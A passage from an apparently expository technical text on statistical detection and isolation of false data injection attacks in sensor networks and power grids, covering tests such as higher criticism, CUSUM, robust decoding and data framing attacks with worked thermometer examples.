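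These asymptotic values are useful for comparing tests, but 10,000 components are too few for them to describe real performance. At a strength of 1.36, the best level is 2.71. About 34 uncorrupted thermometers exceed that level, give or take six, and only three or four of the corrupted ones do. A standard bound on the likelihood ratio shows that no test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect this attack more than 30% of the time. At a strength of 1.58, the maximum test detects the 40 corruptions about 10% of the time. Higher criticism reached 75% detection in the table above only at a strength of 2.5, nearly twice its boundary value.

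If b is below 1/2, more than √n components are corrupted, or more than 100 out of 10,000. The chi-square test can then detect corruptions smaller than the noise, as in the table's last row.

Higher criticism doesn't require Gaussian noise. Donoho and Jin's *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* shows that it also reaches the best possible boundary for a family of noise distributions with lighter and heavier tails, as long as the p-values are computed from the correct distribution. Corruption can change the spread of the false readings as well as their average. According to *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), Cai and co-authors found that this spread has a surprisingly abrupt effect on what can be detected.

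### When the attacker chooses

The theory assumes independent noise. If the 10,000 thermometers instead form 100 groups of 100, and each group sends its readings through one converter that gives them all the same noise, the number of small p-values varies ten times as much as the formula for higher criticism accounts for, so its scores are ten times too large. Setting the threshold by simulating the test with the correct noise restores the false-alarm rate, but the threshold is then higher, which makes attacks harder to detect.

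The theory also assumes that the corrupted components are chosen at random. This assumption is harmless if all components are equally well checked, because higher criticism depends only on the sorted p-values. In a real system, an attacker can choose components whose residuals barely respond to corruption, such as the three village meters in the earlier example. The p-values of these components stay ordinary however large the attack is.

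A third assumption, more important than the first two, is that the attacker in this theory fixes the corruption before seeing the noise. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the noise first. The uncorrupted data are n independent standard normal values. After seeing all of them, the attacker raises each value by a fixed amount a, lowers it by a, or leaves it unchanged. The defender knows a and has to decide whether an attack took place.

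The result depends on the share of values that the adversary leaves unchanged, compared with the threshold

G(a) = (4/π) × Σ (−1)ᵏ/(2k + 1) × exp(−(2k + 1)²π²/(2a²)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

For large n, some test reliably detects the attack if the adversary must keep the unchanged share below G(a), but no test does better than guessing if the adversary can leave slightly more than G(a) unchanged.

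| Shift a, in noise standard deviations | Share left unchanged, G(a) | Values out of 10,000 that can be changed undetectably |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | About 9,900 |
| 2 | 37% | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 73% | About 2,700 |
| 4 | 91% | About 910 |
| 6 | 99.5% | About 54 |

By comparison, if the attacker had to choose 40 values blindly and raise each by 4, higher criticism would almost always detect it.

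The defender's test divides the number line into intervals of width a and colours them alternately black and white, with a black interval centred on zero. An honest sample has a larger share of its values in black intervals than in white ones, and G(a) is the difference between the two shares. Each shift by a moves a value to the other colour. Shifting most of the values can turn the surplus of black into a surplus of white, and to keep the original surplus the adversary must leave at least a share G(a) of the values unshifted.

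The adversary replaces the sample with another ordinary one. It moves each value up, moves it down or leaves it alone, with probabilities that depend on the value. Smirnov chooses these probabilities so that, on average, as many values move from any point x to x + a as move back. The new values are then independent standard normals, like the old ones, so knowing the strategy doesn't help the defender. The adversary also gains little from knowing the defender's test.

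An adversary who must shift every value is easier to detect. The attack is detectable if a is above π/√(log n) and undetectable if a is below π/√(2 log n). The paper does not determine whether it is detectable between these limits, which are about 1.04 and 0.73 for 10,000 values. If the adversary must choose the shifts before seeing the data, the chi-square test detects shifts as small as 0.22 about 95% of the time.

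In a simpler version of the attack, the adversary can add any vector of length R. The adversary rotates the vector of deviations to a random position at distance R from the original, which preserves its length and makes it look like fresh noise. This fails only if the original vector is shorter than R/2, which happens about 0.6% of the time for ten values and R = 3.

However, these attacks do little harm to an estimate that combines the readings. The false sample has the same distribution around the truth as an uncorrupted one, so its average is just as accurate. The attacks harm users who need particular values, such as the reading of thermometer 17 at noon. They also require more access than most attackers have, because the adversary must know the noise in each reading and be able to change any reading. An attacker who wants to move an average has to push the readings in a consistent direction,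 and evidence of that push grows over time.

### The cumulative-sum test

The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, detects a change that starts at an unknown time. Suppose a thermometer's deviation from the known temperature is X_t at time t, and the defender wants to detect a rise of Δ standard deviations. Each reading contributes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ΔX_t − Δ²/2. The test adds these up but never lets the sum fall below zero:

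R_t = max(R_{t−1} + ΔX_t − Δ²/2, 0)

The test raises an alarm when R_t reaches a threshold h. Without an attack, each reading lowers R_t by Δ²/2 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. Once the attack starts, each reading raises R_t by the same amount on average. Resetting at zero prevents readings from before the attack from offsetting this rise.

In this example, Δ is 1, h is 4, and an attacker adds 1 degree from the fifth reading on:

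| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The alarm comes at the tenth reading, the sixth false one, although no deviation is larger than 2.1.

A test that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is not a useful measure. Engineers instead use the *average run length*, the average time to a false alarm when there is no attack. They also measure the *detection delay*, the average time from the start of the attack to the alarm, usually for the worst start time and the worst earlier readings. For CUSUM, the delay is longest when the sum is zero at the start of the attack.

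Raising h from 4 to 5 increases the average run length between false alarms from about 335 readings to about 930, but increases the delay only from about 8 readings to about 10. The delay grows so little because the threshold only has to grow with the logarithm of the average run length. A test that judges each reading separately, with one false alarm per 930 readings, would need about 52 readings on average to detect the same attack.

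Zhang and Wang (2018) note in *Consensus-based Distributed Quickest Detection of Attacks with Unknown Parameters* that CUSUM is optimal by the worst-case measure if the defender knows the distributions before and after the attack. An attacker can exploit a wrong guess about Δ. In this example, a corruption of half a degree doesn't raise the sum on average, so with h = 5 the delay grows from 10 readings to about 38.

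### An unknown number of corrupted streams

When there are many components, the defender can compute a CUSUM score for each, but again has to choose how to combine the scores. Taking the largest score suits the case where one component is corrupted, while a rule by Mei that adds up all the scores suits the case where many are. *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (Huang, 2023) proposes a rule for any number of corrupted components.

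The *sparsity-likelihood rule* considers every possible start time within a window. For each one, it averages each component's readings since then and converts the average into a p-value p. With N components, the component's contribution is

ℓ(p) = log(1 + λ₁ (log N / N) f₁(p) + λ₂ f₂(p) / √(N log N))

where f₁(p) = 1/(p(2 − log p)²) − 1/2 and f₂(p) = 1/√p − 2. The rule adds up the contributions of all the components, takes the largest total over the start times, and raises an alarm if that total reaches a threshold.

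As p shrinks, f₁ grows almost as fast as 1/p, so it is sensitive to a few extremely small p-values, while f₂ grows only as 1/√p and is sensitive to many moderately small ones. Both functions average to zero over p-values from uncorrupted sources, so for a given start time the total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

With N = 100 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, a component contributes −0.04 if its p-value is 0.5, 0.38 if it is 0.01, and 5.4 if it is one in a million. One component with a one-in-a-million p-value therefore contributes about as much as fourteen or fifteen with p-values of 0.01.

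Huang compared rules on 100 simulated components, some of which rose by one standard deviation at the same time. All the rules had an average run length of about 5,000 readings. The detection delays for other researchers' rules come from an earlier study by Chan.

| Rule | 1 corrupted | 3 corrupted | 10 corrupted | 30 corrupted | 100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of CUSUM scores (Mei) | 53.2 | 23.0 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
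| Mei's rule, adjusted for 10% corrupted | 26.4 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Mixture likelihood for 10% corrupted (Xie and Siegmund) | 31.6 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Sparsity likelihood, λ₂ = 1 | 25.9 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Sparsity likelihood, λ₂ = 1.99 | 28.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The version with λ₂ = 1 has the shortest delay of the first four rules in every column. The version with λ₂ = 1.99, the value used in the optimality theorem, is slower than the adjusted form of Mei's rule when only one component is corrupted. Each delay for the sparsity-likelihood rule is an average over only 500 simulated attacks, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance. A modified mixture rule by Chan, which is not in the table, performed almost as well as Huang's.

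The optimality theorem says that no rule with the same average run length has a shorter delay, to leading order, as the number of components grows. The average run length has to grow too, with its logarithm proportional to a power of N. There are three cases:

- If many components are corrupted, the delay tends to a single reading.
- For intermediate numbers, it grows with log N. After t readings, a shift of Δ has a strength of Δ√t, and the delay is the time this takes to reach a version of the detection boundary that allows for the repeated testing.
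- If very few are corrupted, it is 2/(Δ²V) times the logarithm of the average run length, where V is the number of corrupted components.

By these formulas, the dividing lines for the simulated system are at roughly 9 and 29 corrupted components. The formulas predict a delay of 17 readings for one corrupted component, but the delay in the simulations was 26 to 29. As with the detection boundary, the theorem is more reliable for ranking rules than for predicting their delays.

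The theorem's threshold is also conservative. The theorem gives a threshold of 18.4 to guarantee an average run length of 5,000, whereas simulation gives about 7. The higher threshold would lengthen every detection delay to achieve a longer run length than the operator asked for.

Because the rule uses only p-values, it also works for count data. In one of Huang's simulations, each component averaged 0.015 events per time step, and corruption raised that average to 0.3. The detection delay was 27.6 steps with one corrupted component and 5.3 with ten.

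The theorem assumes that the components are independent and that the defender knows their honest average. All the corrupted components must also shift at the same moment, by the same amount, and stay corrupted. Zhang and Wang relax some of these assumptions for sensors that each report only whether a reading is above a cutoff. They allow the true value to be unknown and each attacked sensor to have its own constant corruption. Their test estimates both from the data, so every new reading changes the estimates used for all the earlier ones, and the sum has no simple update from one step to the next. Estimating these values may also make it impossible to control the average run length, unless the system starts with a long enough period in which nobody can tamper with it.

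### Corruption that moves between components

In the hardest case, the state changes unpredictably and the attacker can corrupt a different set of components at every step. Zhang and Wang study this case for power grids in *Quickest Detection of Time-Varying False Data Injection Attacks in Dynamic Linear Regression Models* (2018). They assume only that every nonzero entry in the part of the corruption that remains in the residuals has a size between two known limits, ρ_L and ρ_U.

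The first test, the generalised CUSUM, finds the best-fitting set and sizes of corruptions at every step and adds up the resulting log-likelihood ratios. With M components, it has to search about 2^M sets at each step. The relaxed generalised CUSUM avoids this search by ignoring how residuals constrain one another. It gives each component its own score, which is positive if the component's residual is larger than ρ_L/2, and adds the positive scores to a running total. The computation at each step therefore grows only in proportion to M.

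Because the test drops the negative scores, the total never falls or resets, and it grows slowly even when nothing is corrupted. The threshold therefore has to be proportional to the average run length, which is the average time between false alarms. In an ordinary CUSUM, the threshold only has to be proportional to the logarithm of that time. Doubling the average run length therefore roughly doubles this test's worst-case delay.

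For the ten thermometers, with limits of 3 and 10 degrees, the total grows by about 1.4 per step without an attack and by about 12.7 if one thermometer reads 5 degrees too high. An average run length of 5,000 steps requires a threshold of about 6,900, so an attack that begins when monitoring starts goes undetected for about 550 steps. The largest-normalised-residual test, run at every step with the same average run length, would detect it in one or two steps. The paper's formula, which guarantees the run length, gives a threshold of about 514,000, which would increase the delay to about 40,000 steps.

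The example also doesn't quite fit the paper's model. An error of 5 degrees in one thermometer changes each of the other nine residuals by 0.5, so ρ_L could be at most 0.5. A value that low would make the total grow faster when there is no attack.

The relaxed test makes more sense when the noise is tiny compared with the smallest corruption of interest, because honest scores are then almost always zero. Zhang and Wang make this point themselves and report quick detection in simulations on a standard power grid. For noisier sensors, a simple fix is to subtract a fixed allowance from the chi-square total at each step and keep a running sum of the results. For the thermometers, the total averages 9 without an attack and 17.1 if one thermometer is 3 degrees off. With an allowance of 13, the sum falls on average without an attack and rises during one, so it can reset at zero like an ordinary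 CUSUM.

Even a well-designed test takes much longer to detect corruption that moves between sensors. If one thermometer stays corrupted, averaging its residuals exposes the error, as in the previous section. But if the error moves among all ten thermometers and affects each equally often, they all have the same average error. An equal error on every thermometer is an unobservable attack, so averaging can't detect it. The squared residuals are still larger than they would be without corruption, but the excess is small compared with their random variation.

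Suppose the attacker always corrupts one thermometer at a time. The approximate number of steps needed to detect this 90% of the time, with 5% false alarms over the whole record, is:

| Where the error is | Test | Error of 1 degree | Error of 0.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thermometer ten | Average each thermometer's residuals, then take the largest | 19 | 75 |
| Alternating between nine and ten | The same | 60 | 240 |
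| Moving through all ten in turn | Chi-square test on all the residuals together | 210 | 3,100 |

Halving the error makes detection take four times as long in the first two rows and about fifteen times as long in the third. In all three rows, the estimated temperature is off by a tenth of the error at each step.

An attacker can move the corruption only among components they have access to. One who controls all ten thermometers at once can do better by adding 0.1 degrees to each, an unobservable attack that shifts the estimate just as much. The third row therefore describes an attacker who can reach any sensor but only a few at a time, for example by aiming a radar spoofer at different sensors in turn. Against this attacker, the defender can use the squared residuals or, if the true state is predictable, check the estimate against its predicted path, as a later section explains.

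## Finding the corrupted components and working without them

An alarm shows only that some component is probably corrupted. To keep the system running, the operator has to decide which readings to ignore. Most procedures identify the suspect components, estimate the state again without their readings, and test whether the remaining readings are consistent.

For the ten thermometers, the k = 1 test flags thermometer ten. Without it, the total squared residual is 5.98, below the 5% limit of 15.51 for eight degrees of freedom, so the operator stops searching.

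That last check can miss a second, smaller corruption because the operator used the residuals to choose which reading to remove. If all ten thermometers are uncorrupted and the operator drops the one farthest from the mean, the total for the rest averages about 5, compared with 8 for nine thermometers chosen in advance. A limit based on the average of 8 is therefore too loose, and the operator should instead set it by simulating the whole procedure, including the removal.

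A test can also correctly detect corruption but identify the wrong component. Two components may have similar effects on the readings, which is why Anguluri's test detected 95% of faults but identified the correct mass in only 72% of trials. The attacker may also control more components than can be identified from the readings, or the operator may remove components in a bad order.

### Searching for the largest consistent subset

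The most direct procedure leaves out as few measurements as possible, as long as the rest pass the test and still determine the state. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath, 2015) treats this as the optimal way to remove bad data. The operator needs H, the noise level and a threshold. The search starts with all the components, then tries leaving out each one, then each pair, and so on. It stops at the first subset that passes or when it reaches the attack limit k. Without noise, it always finds the right set if every unobservable attack needs more than 2k components.

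The number of subsets grows quickly, but many systems have several sensors that provide the same information. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) groups sensors into types. Two sensors belong to the same type if, without noise or attacks, a record of one sensor's readings can be converted into a record of the other's. Sensors of the same type can measure different quantities. In the paper's model of an F-16, the sensors for angle of attack and pitch rate belong to one type because the readings of either one over time determine the same state.

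Suppose the attacker controls at most k sensors, and any corruption is large compared with the noise. If there are more than 2k sensors of one type, their median is close to the honest value, so any sensor far from the median is corrupted. If a type has more than k sensors and they all agree, they are all honest, because the attacker can't control them all. If a type has k or fewer sensors and they all agree, either all are honest or all are corrupted. The search then covers only the candidate sets that fit these findings. In the paper's example, this cut their number from 15 to an average of 5. Corruptions small enough to pass the agreement check can remain, but the paper gives a bound on the error they cause.

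### Decoding by absolute values

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) treats the problem as error correction. The system has known equations and no noise, and the attacker can add anything to the readings of a fixed set of sensors. The decoder looks for the starting state that disagrees with the fewest sensors over T time steps. It can correct k corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable over those steps.

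Counting disagreements again requires a search over sets, so the practical decoder minimises the total size of the disagreements. For a single snapshot, it chooses the x that minimises

Σ |zᵢ − hᵢx|

where hᵢ is row i of H. Like the lasso, this is a convex problem. For thermometers in one room, the solution is the median.

To see why the decoder's guarantee holds, suppose the estimate moves away from the true state by c. Each uncorrupted reading then adds |hᵢc| to the total, and each corrupted reading can reduce it by at most |hᵢc|. The true state therefore gives the lowest total if, for every nonzero c, the sum of |hᵢc| over the corrupted components is less than the sum over the uncorrupted ones.

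For ten identical thermometers, this holds for up to four corruptions, the same limit as for exhaustive search. In the earlier example with two sensitive sensors and eight ordinary ones, the decoder is guaranteed to correct only one corruption, whereas exhaustive search can correct four. The sensitive sensors' readings change by 10 units per degree, so they have a combined weight of 20, against 8 for the ordinary ones. If an attacker adds 40 units to both sensitive sensors' readings, the decoder returns a temperature 4 degrees too high. Converting all the readings to degrees first turns the decoder into a median and restores the limit of four, but the median doesn't take into account that the sensitive sensors are ten times as precise.

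Fawzi and colleagues also show that if a controller can stabilise the system despite attacks on its sensors, then a decoder can recover the state despite those attacks. An engineer can therefore build an attack-resistant estimator and attach a standard controller to it.

Assuming that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed is a serious restriction. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) describes a decoder, also based on absolute values, for attackers who switch sensors over time. It proves that this decoder can correct as many attacked sensors as the one by Fawzi and colleagues. The decoded states then go through a Kalman filter, which handles noise and occasional decoding errors by predicting each state from the last one and correcting the prediction with new data. The paper demonstrates the combination on two simulated drone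 examples.

### Kalman filters on subsets of sensors

Mishra and colleagues build noise into the search itself. The operator must know the system's equations, the noise variances and the attack limit k. With p sensors, the procedure is:

1. Choose a subset of p − k sensors and run a Kalman filter on their readings alone.
2. At each step in a time window, subtract the filter's predictions from the next block of readings.
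3. Average the squares and products of these differences over the window, and compare them with the values expected without an attack. The operator can calculate those values in advance.
4. If no average is too far above its expected value, use this subset's estimate. Otherwise, try another subset.

The subset that passes may still contain corrupted sensors, but at most k of its p − k sensors are corrupted. At least p − 2k are therefore uncorrupted, and the method requires that any p − 2k sensors be enough to determine the state. If corrupted sensors had moved the estimate far from the true state, the uncorrupted sensors' readings would differ from the predictions by more than noise explains. Any corrupted sensors in a passing subset have therefore moved the estimate only a little, so the operator can rely on it without knowing exactly which sensors are corrupted.

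With a long enough window, the average squared error is, with high probability, at most slightly above that of the least accurate subset of p − k honest sensors. No method can guarantee a lower error in the worst case, because the attacker can make k sensors always report zero. Even an operator who knows which sensors those are can then use only the other p − k. The guarantee requires a fixed corrupted set and an attacker who can't predict future noise. Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, also point out that the method provides no estimate until the window is long enough to decide.

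Mishra and colleagues use a logic solver to avoid trying every subset. Each sensor has a variable that is 1 if the sensor is corrupted and 0 if it isn't, and at most k of these variables can be 1. The solver proposes a set of corrupted sensors, and the Kalman test checks the rest. If the test fails, the solver adds the rule that at least one of the sensors just tested is corrupted.

Rules that involve fewer sensors save the most work because they exclude more possibilities. Three sensors have eight possible combinations of corrupted and uncorrupted. The rule "at least one of the three is corrupted" excludes one combination, while "the third is corrupted" excludes four. When a subset fails the test, Mishra and colleagues therefore remove sensors from it and test again, looking for a smaller group that must contain a corrupted sensor.

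The same reasoning applies to the thermometers. Thermometers one and ten differ by 4.5 degrees, and the highest and lowest of ten uncorrupted thermometers differ by more than 4.47 degrees only 5% of the time. The solver can therefore add the rule that at least one of these two is corrupted. With k = 4, there are 386 possible sets of corrupted thermometers, including the empty set, and the rule excludes the 163 that contain neither thermometer.

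### Identification without a model

Anand, Chong and Teixeira (2023), in *Data-Driven Identification of Attack-free Sensors in Networked Control Systems*, consider an operator who doesn't know the system's equations but recorded its inputs and outputs before any attack. With N sensors and at most M attacked, their method learns a separate model from these recordings for every subset of N − M sensors, then uses the models to identify attack-free sensors during operation. They suggest that one practical way to choose M is to count the channels whose encryption keys haven't been updated recently.

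The method of Shinohara and colleagues allows the recordings themselves to be corrupted. It builds a matrix by placing the inputs and outputs from q successive steps in one column, those from the next overlapping window in the next column, and so on. In a noiseless linear system with m inputs and n state variables, the columns of uncorrupted data can vary in only mq + n independent directions, and this number is the *rank* of the matrix. A corrupted sensor usually adds directions that the system could not produce.

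The operator leaves out every set of up to k sensors in turn and computes the rank of the remaining data. If all the ranks are equal, the method reports no attack. Otherwise, it identifies the set whose removal gives the lowest rank as corrupted, choosing the smallest set if several tie. Shinohara and colleagues simulated three rotating masses joined by shafts, with five sensors and 500 samples, and replaced the readings of sensors four and five with false ones. The rank was 16 without those two sensors and 18 for every other choice. ROBPCA, a standard method for finding outliers, detected nothing.

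According to their theorem, this works for every attack on at most k sensors if the system stays observable whichever k sensors are removed. But an attacker who doubles one sensor's readings throughout the recording leaves every rank unchanged. The data look as if that sensor were simply twice as sensitive, and an operator without a model can't rule that out.

The second version of the method, which assumes a clean period, can detect the doubling when it starts or stops. The simulation of this version corrupted four of the five sensors outside two clean periods, and the method identified all four. The operator didn't need to know when the clean periods were, because the rank changes as the data pass from clean to corrupted. Measurement noise would also add directions, a problem that Shinohara and colleagues leave to future work.

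| Procedure | What the operator needs | Corruptions it can always handle | Work for 20 sensors and k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest consistent subset | H and the noise level | Fewer than half the size of the smallest unobservable attack (without noise) | Up to 6,196 fits |
| Absolute-value decoding | The system's equations | Sometimes fewer, depending on H (without noise) | One convex problem |
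| Kalman filters on subsets | The system's equations, the noise variances, a long window | As for the first method, in the sense that the estimate stays accurate | Up to 4,845 filters |
| Rank tests on recordings | Noiseless data and varied inputs | Up to k in the published theorem, which overlooks constant rescaling | Up to 6,196 ranks |

### Attacks that shift the blame

An attacker can exploit the removal step by causing an alarm on purpose. The attacker starts from an unobservable attack, a = Hc, that would require corrupting d meters, and corrupts only some of them. The uncorrupted meters in the group then disagree with the corrupted ones. If the operator removes those uncorrupted meters, the remaining readings fit the false state x + c exactly.

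In the village example, an attacker must control three meters to make an attack unobservable. Suppose the attacker controls only two, the consumption meter and the line meter, and adds 3 MW to each. The substation meter's reading is now inconsistent with both. The operator can make the readings consistent by removing either the substation meter or the two corrupted meters. An operator who removes as few meters as possible will discard the uncorrupted substation meter and conclude that the village draws 8 MW instead of 5.

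Removing one component at a time, the usual shortcut in power grids, is also vulnerable. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and an attacker who controls the gateway adds 5 degrees to thermometers 3 to 8. The operator removes thermometers until the chi-square test passes. Ignoring noise, the procedure goes as follows:

| Thermometers in use | Honest ones left | Estimated temperature | Total squared residual | 5% limit |
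|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 23.0 | 60.0 | 16.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 15.51 |
| 8 | 2 | 23.8 | 37.5 | 14.07 |
| 7 | 1 | 24.3 | 21.4 | 12.59 |
| 6 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 11.07 |

The operator removes all four uncorrupted thermometers, and the final consistency check passes. Acting on the alarm raises the error from 3 degrees to 5.

Kim, Tong and Thomas (2013), in *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation*, named this the data framing attack. They call a group of meters critical if removing all of them leaves the state undetermined but removing only some of them doesn't. They prove that controlling half of a critical group is enough to shift the estimate by any amount, under a condition that holds for the critical groups they examined in standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses. The attacker chooses the corruption to make the honest meters' normalised residuals as large as possible, which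 reduces to finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. They designed the attack with a linear model of the grid, and it also worked in simulations with the more realistic nonlinear model.

When a few components dominate the fit, an attacker may need to corrupt far fewer than half of all the components. In the example with two sensitive sensors, adding 40 units to both gives the eight ordinary sensors the largest normalised residuals, so the one-at-a-time procedure discards all eight.

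Kim and colleagues assume the attacker knows H but doesn't need to see the current readings. Keeping H secret is not a reliable defence, because *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (2014) shows how to design framing attacks from recorded measurements. However, this design doesn't guarantee that the operator will remove every framed meter.

Protecting some meters from tampering can still leave a grid open to attack. If the village's substation meter is tamper-proof, an unobservable attack on the village is impossible, but the two-meter attack above still works. Deka and colleagues show that, for grids with meters on lines and at buses, a framing attack always exists if fewer than half of the measurements are protected. They omit the proof, but a counting argument explains the result. Each line measurement involves two buses, and a bus measurement can be treated as involving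 that bus and a fixed reference, so adding up the measurements at every bus, including the reference, counts each measurement twice. If fewer than half of all measurements are protected, some bus must have fewer than half of its own measurements protected, and the attacker can target that bus.

However, this result assumes the operator may remove protected meters. Refusing to remove the tamper-proof substation meter blocks the attack on the village. That meter can still break down, so someone should inspect it when it disagrees with the others.

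The list of possible break-ins also helps the operator judge whether the procedure removed the right components. In the thermometer example, it removed thermometers 1, 2, 9 and 10. Apart from a break-in at the logging server, no single break-in on the list could corrupt all four. A single break-in at the gateway could corrupt 3 to 8, so the operator has good reason to prefer that explanation, even though it involves more thermometers. The removed readings are also worth checking. All four were 20 degrees, and that agreement is a sign that the data have two competing explanations.

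### The cost of exclusion

Leaving out an uncorrupted component makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of a mean of n thermometers is 1/√n degrees, so wrongly excluding one of ten thermometers raises it by about 5%, from 0.316 to 0.333 degrees, and wrongly excluding four raises it by 29%, to 0.408 degrees.

Keeping a corrupted thermometer can produce a larger error than excluding it. If it reads b degrees too high, the mean of all ten thermometers has an expected squared error of 0.1 + b²/100, compared with 0.111 for the mean of the other nine. Excluding it is therefore better once b exceeds about 1.05 degrees. The k = 1 test detects an error of 3 degrees only 54% of the time, so it misses many corrupted thermometers that would be worth excluding.

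Excluding components also removes the extra readings that make detection possible. A system can identify up to four corrupted thermometers out of ten, but only two out of six. On the three-meter power line, excluding any one meter leaves no way to check the other two. An attacker who can get sound components excluded can use this to prepare a second attack.

### Limiting a component's influence, or asking a person

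The operator can also limit the influence of extreme readings without identifying which components are corrupted. Ren and colleagues study identical sensors that measure one fixed quantity, with at most k of them corrupted. They average each sensor's readings over time, discard the k highest and k lowest averages, and take the mean of the rest. This *trimmed mean* is optimal in that, for any given error size, the worst-case probability of a larger error shrinks at the fastest possible rate as readings accumulate.

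The next table compares several estimates from the ten thermometers. The last column shows how far each estimate shifts, on average, if one thermometer reads far too high.

| Estimate | Result on the example | Standard error if all are honest | Shift from one very high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 20.33 | 0.316 | Unlimited |
| Mean without thermometer ten | 20.00 | 0.333 | None if it is thermometer ten, otherwise unlimited |
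| Lasso with h = 2.81 | 20.30 | About 0.32 | About 0.30 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 20.15 | 0.325 | 0.19 |
| Median | 20.15 | 0.372 | 0.14 |

The trimmed mean discards two readings but is still slightly more precise than a mean of nine thermometers chosen in advance, because extreme readings carry little information about the centre of Gaussian noise. It works well while the operator is unsure which thermometer is corrupted. But it leaves a small bias for as long as the corruption lasts, so excluding a component is better once there is firm evidence that it is corrupted. Neither trimming nor exclusion helps against the gateway attacker, who controls six of the ten thermometers and can move the median as far as they like.

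A person can use evidence that isn't in the readings, such as a handheld thermometer, an access log or a visit to the device. This takes time, so it makes sense to refer a case only when the readings can't settle it (as with a mismatch on the three-meter power line), when two explanations fit almost equally well, or when excluding the suspects would leave part of the state unchecked. Until the person answers, the system can use a trimmed mean or, where a wrong estimate could cause harm, take an action that is safe under both explanations.

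## When most components may be corrupted

Trimming, exclusion and the search for a small set of suspects all fail against the gateway attacker, who controls six of the ten thermometers. If s thermometers read m degrees too high, each corrupted one's residual rises by m(10 − s)/10, and each honest one's falls by sm/10. The squares of these changes add up to the visible squared size of the attack:

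m² × s(10 − s)/10

Replacing s with 10 − s leaves this unchanged. For a 3-degree attack without noise:

| Thermometers raised | Visible squared size | Error of the mean | Smallest set that explains the readings | Error after excluding that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.3 | The corrupted one | 0 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 1.2 | The four corrupted ones | 0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | The four honest ones | 3 |
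| 9 | 8.1 | 2.7 | The honest one | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 | None | 3 |

The chi-square test raises an alarm about 93% of the time whether four or six of the ten thermometers are corrupted. But with six corrupted, a test that favors explanations with fewer corruptions wrongly identifies the four uncorrupted thermometers as the corrupted ones, as the one-at-a-time procedure did in the previous section. If all ten readings are raised, the attack is unobservable.

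*A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2016) shows that the same symmetry holds in systems that change over time. An attacker can shift the readings of any set of sensors so that the outputs are the same as if the system had started in a different state and all the other sensors had been attacked. To tell the two attacks apart, the defender needs information that the attacker can't change.

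### Prior knowledge of the state

Suppose past records show that the room averages 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The mean reading of ten uncorrupted thermometers then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/10), or 1.05 degrees, around 20. If all ten read 3.3 degrees too high, their mean is expected to be 3.3/1.05 = 3.15 standard deviations above 20, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the attack about 88% of the time.

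If the room's temperature has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the score falls to 3.3/√9.1 = 1.09 and the detection rate falls to about 19%. Even a thousand thermometers would raise the score only to 1.10.

The prior changes the matrix P that produces the residuals, as described in the section on likelihood-ratio tests. If all ten thermometers shift by the same amount, a prior with standard deviation τ leaves a fraction 1/(1 + 10τ²) of the shift's squared size visible in the residuals. That is 9% for τ = 1 and 1% for τ = 3.

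A prior can also help decide between a group of six thermometers and a group of four. Suppose four read 20 degrees, six read 23, and the prior is centred on 20. The prior fits the four exactly. With τ = 1, trusting the six instead adds 9/(1 + 1/6) = 7.7 to the squared residual. With τ = 3, it adds only 1.0, which is too little to choose between the groups.

The main weakness of using a prior is that it can't distinguish unusual readings from false ones. If the room really is 3.3 degrees warmer than usual, the test is just as likely to raise an alarm as it is under the attack. An overconfident prior causes frequent false alarms. If the operator assumes a standard deviation of 1 degree and the true value is 3, about half of all uncorrupted readings trigger an alarm. An attacker can also keep the false readings within the normal range. The test with τ = 1 detects a shift of 1 degree in all ten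 thermometers only about 16% of the time.

Physical laws can provide a stronger prior than past averages. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people walk along each street in Melbourne, although counters cover only 1.18% of the walkable segments. Its model uses the rule that people who enter a junction must leave it, apart from those who enter or exit buildings, stations and car parks. The paper measures how much this rule reduces the largest error an attacker can cause when they know the whole model and optimise against it.

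The reduction was 54% when one counter was compromised, but only 19% when a third were. An attacker who controls more counters has more freedom to fake counts consistent with a crowd moving through the streets. When the researchers replaced the street network with a graph based on distance, the reduction was 9%, so most of the benefit came from the conservation rule. Setting the alarm threshold also requires assuming that some past period was free of attacks, which Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues describe as unverifiable.

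### Components the attacker cannot alter

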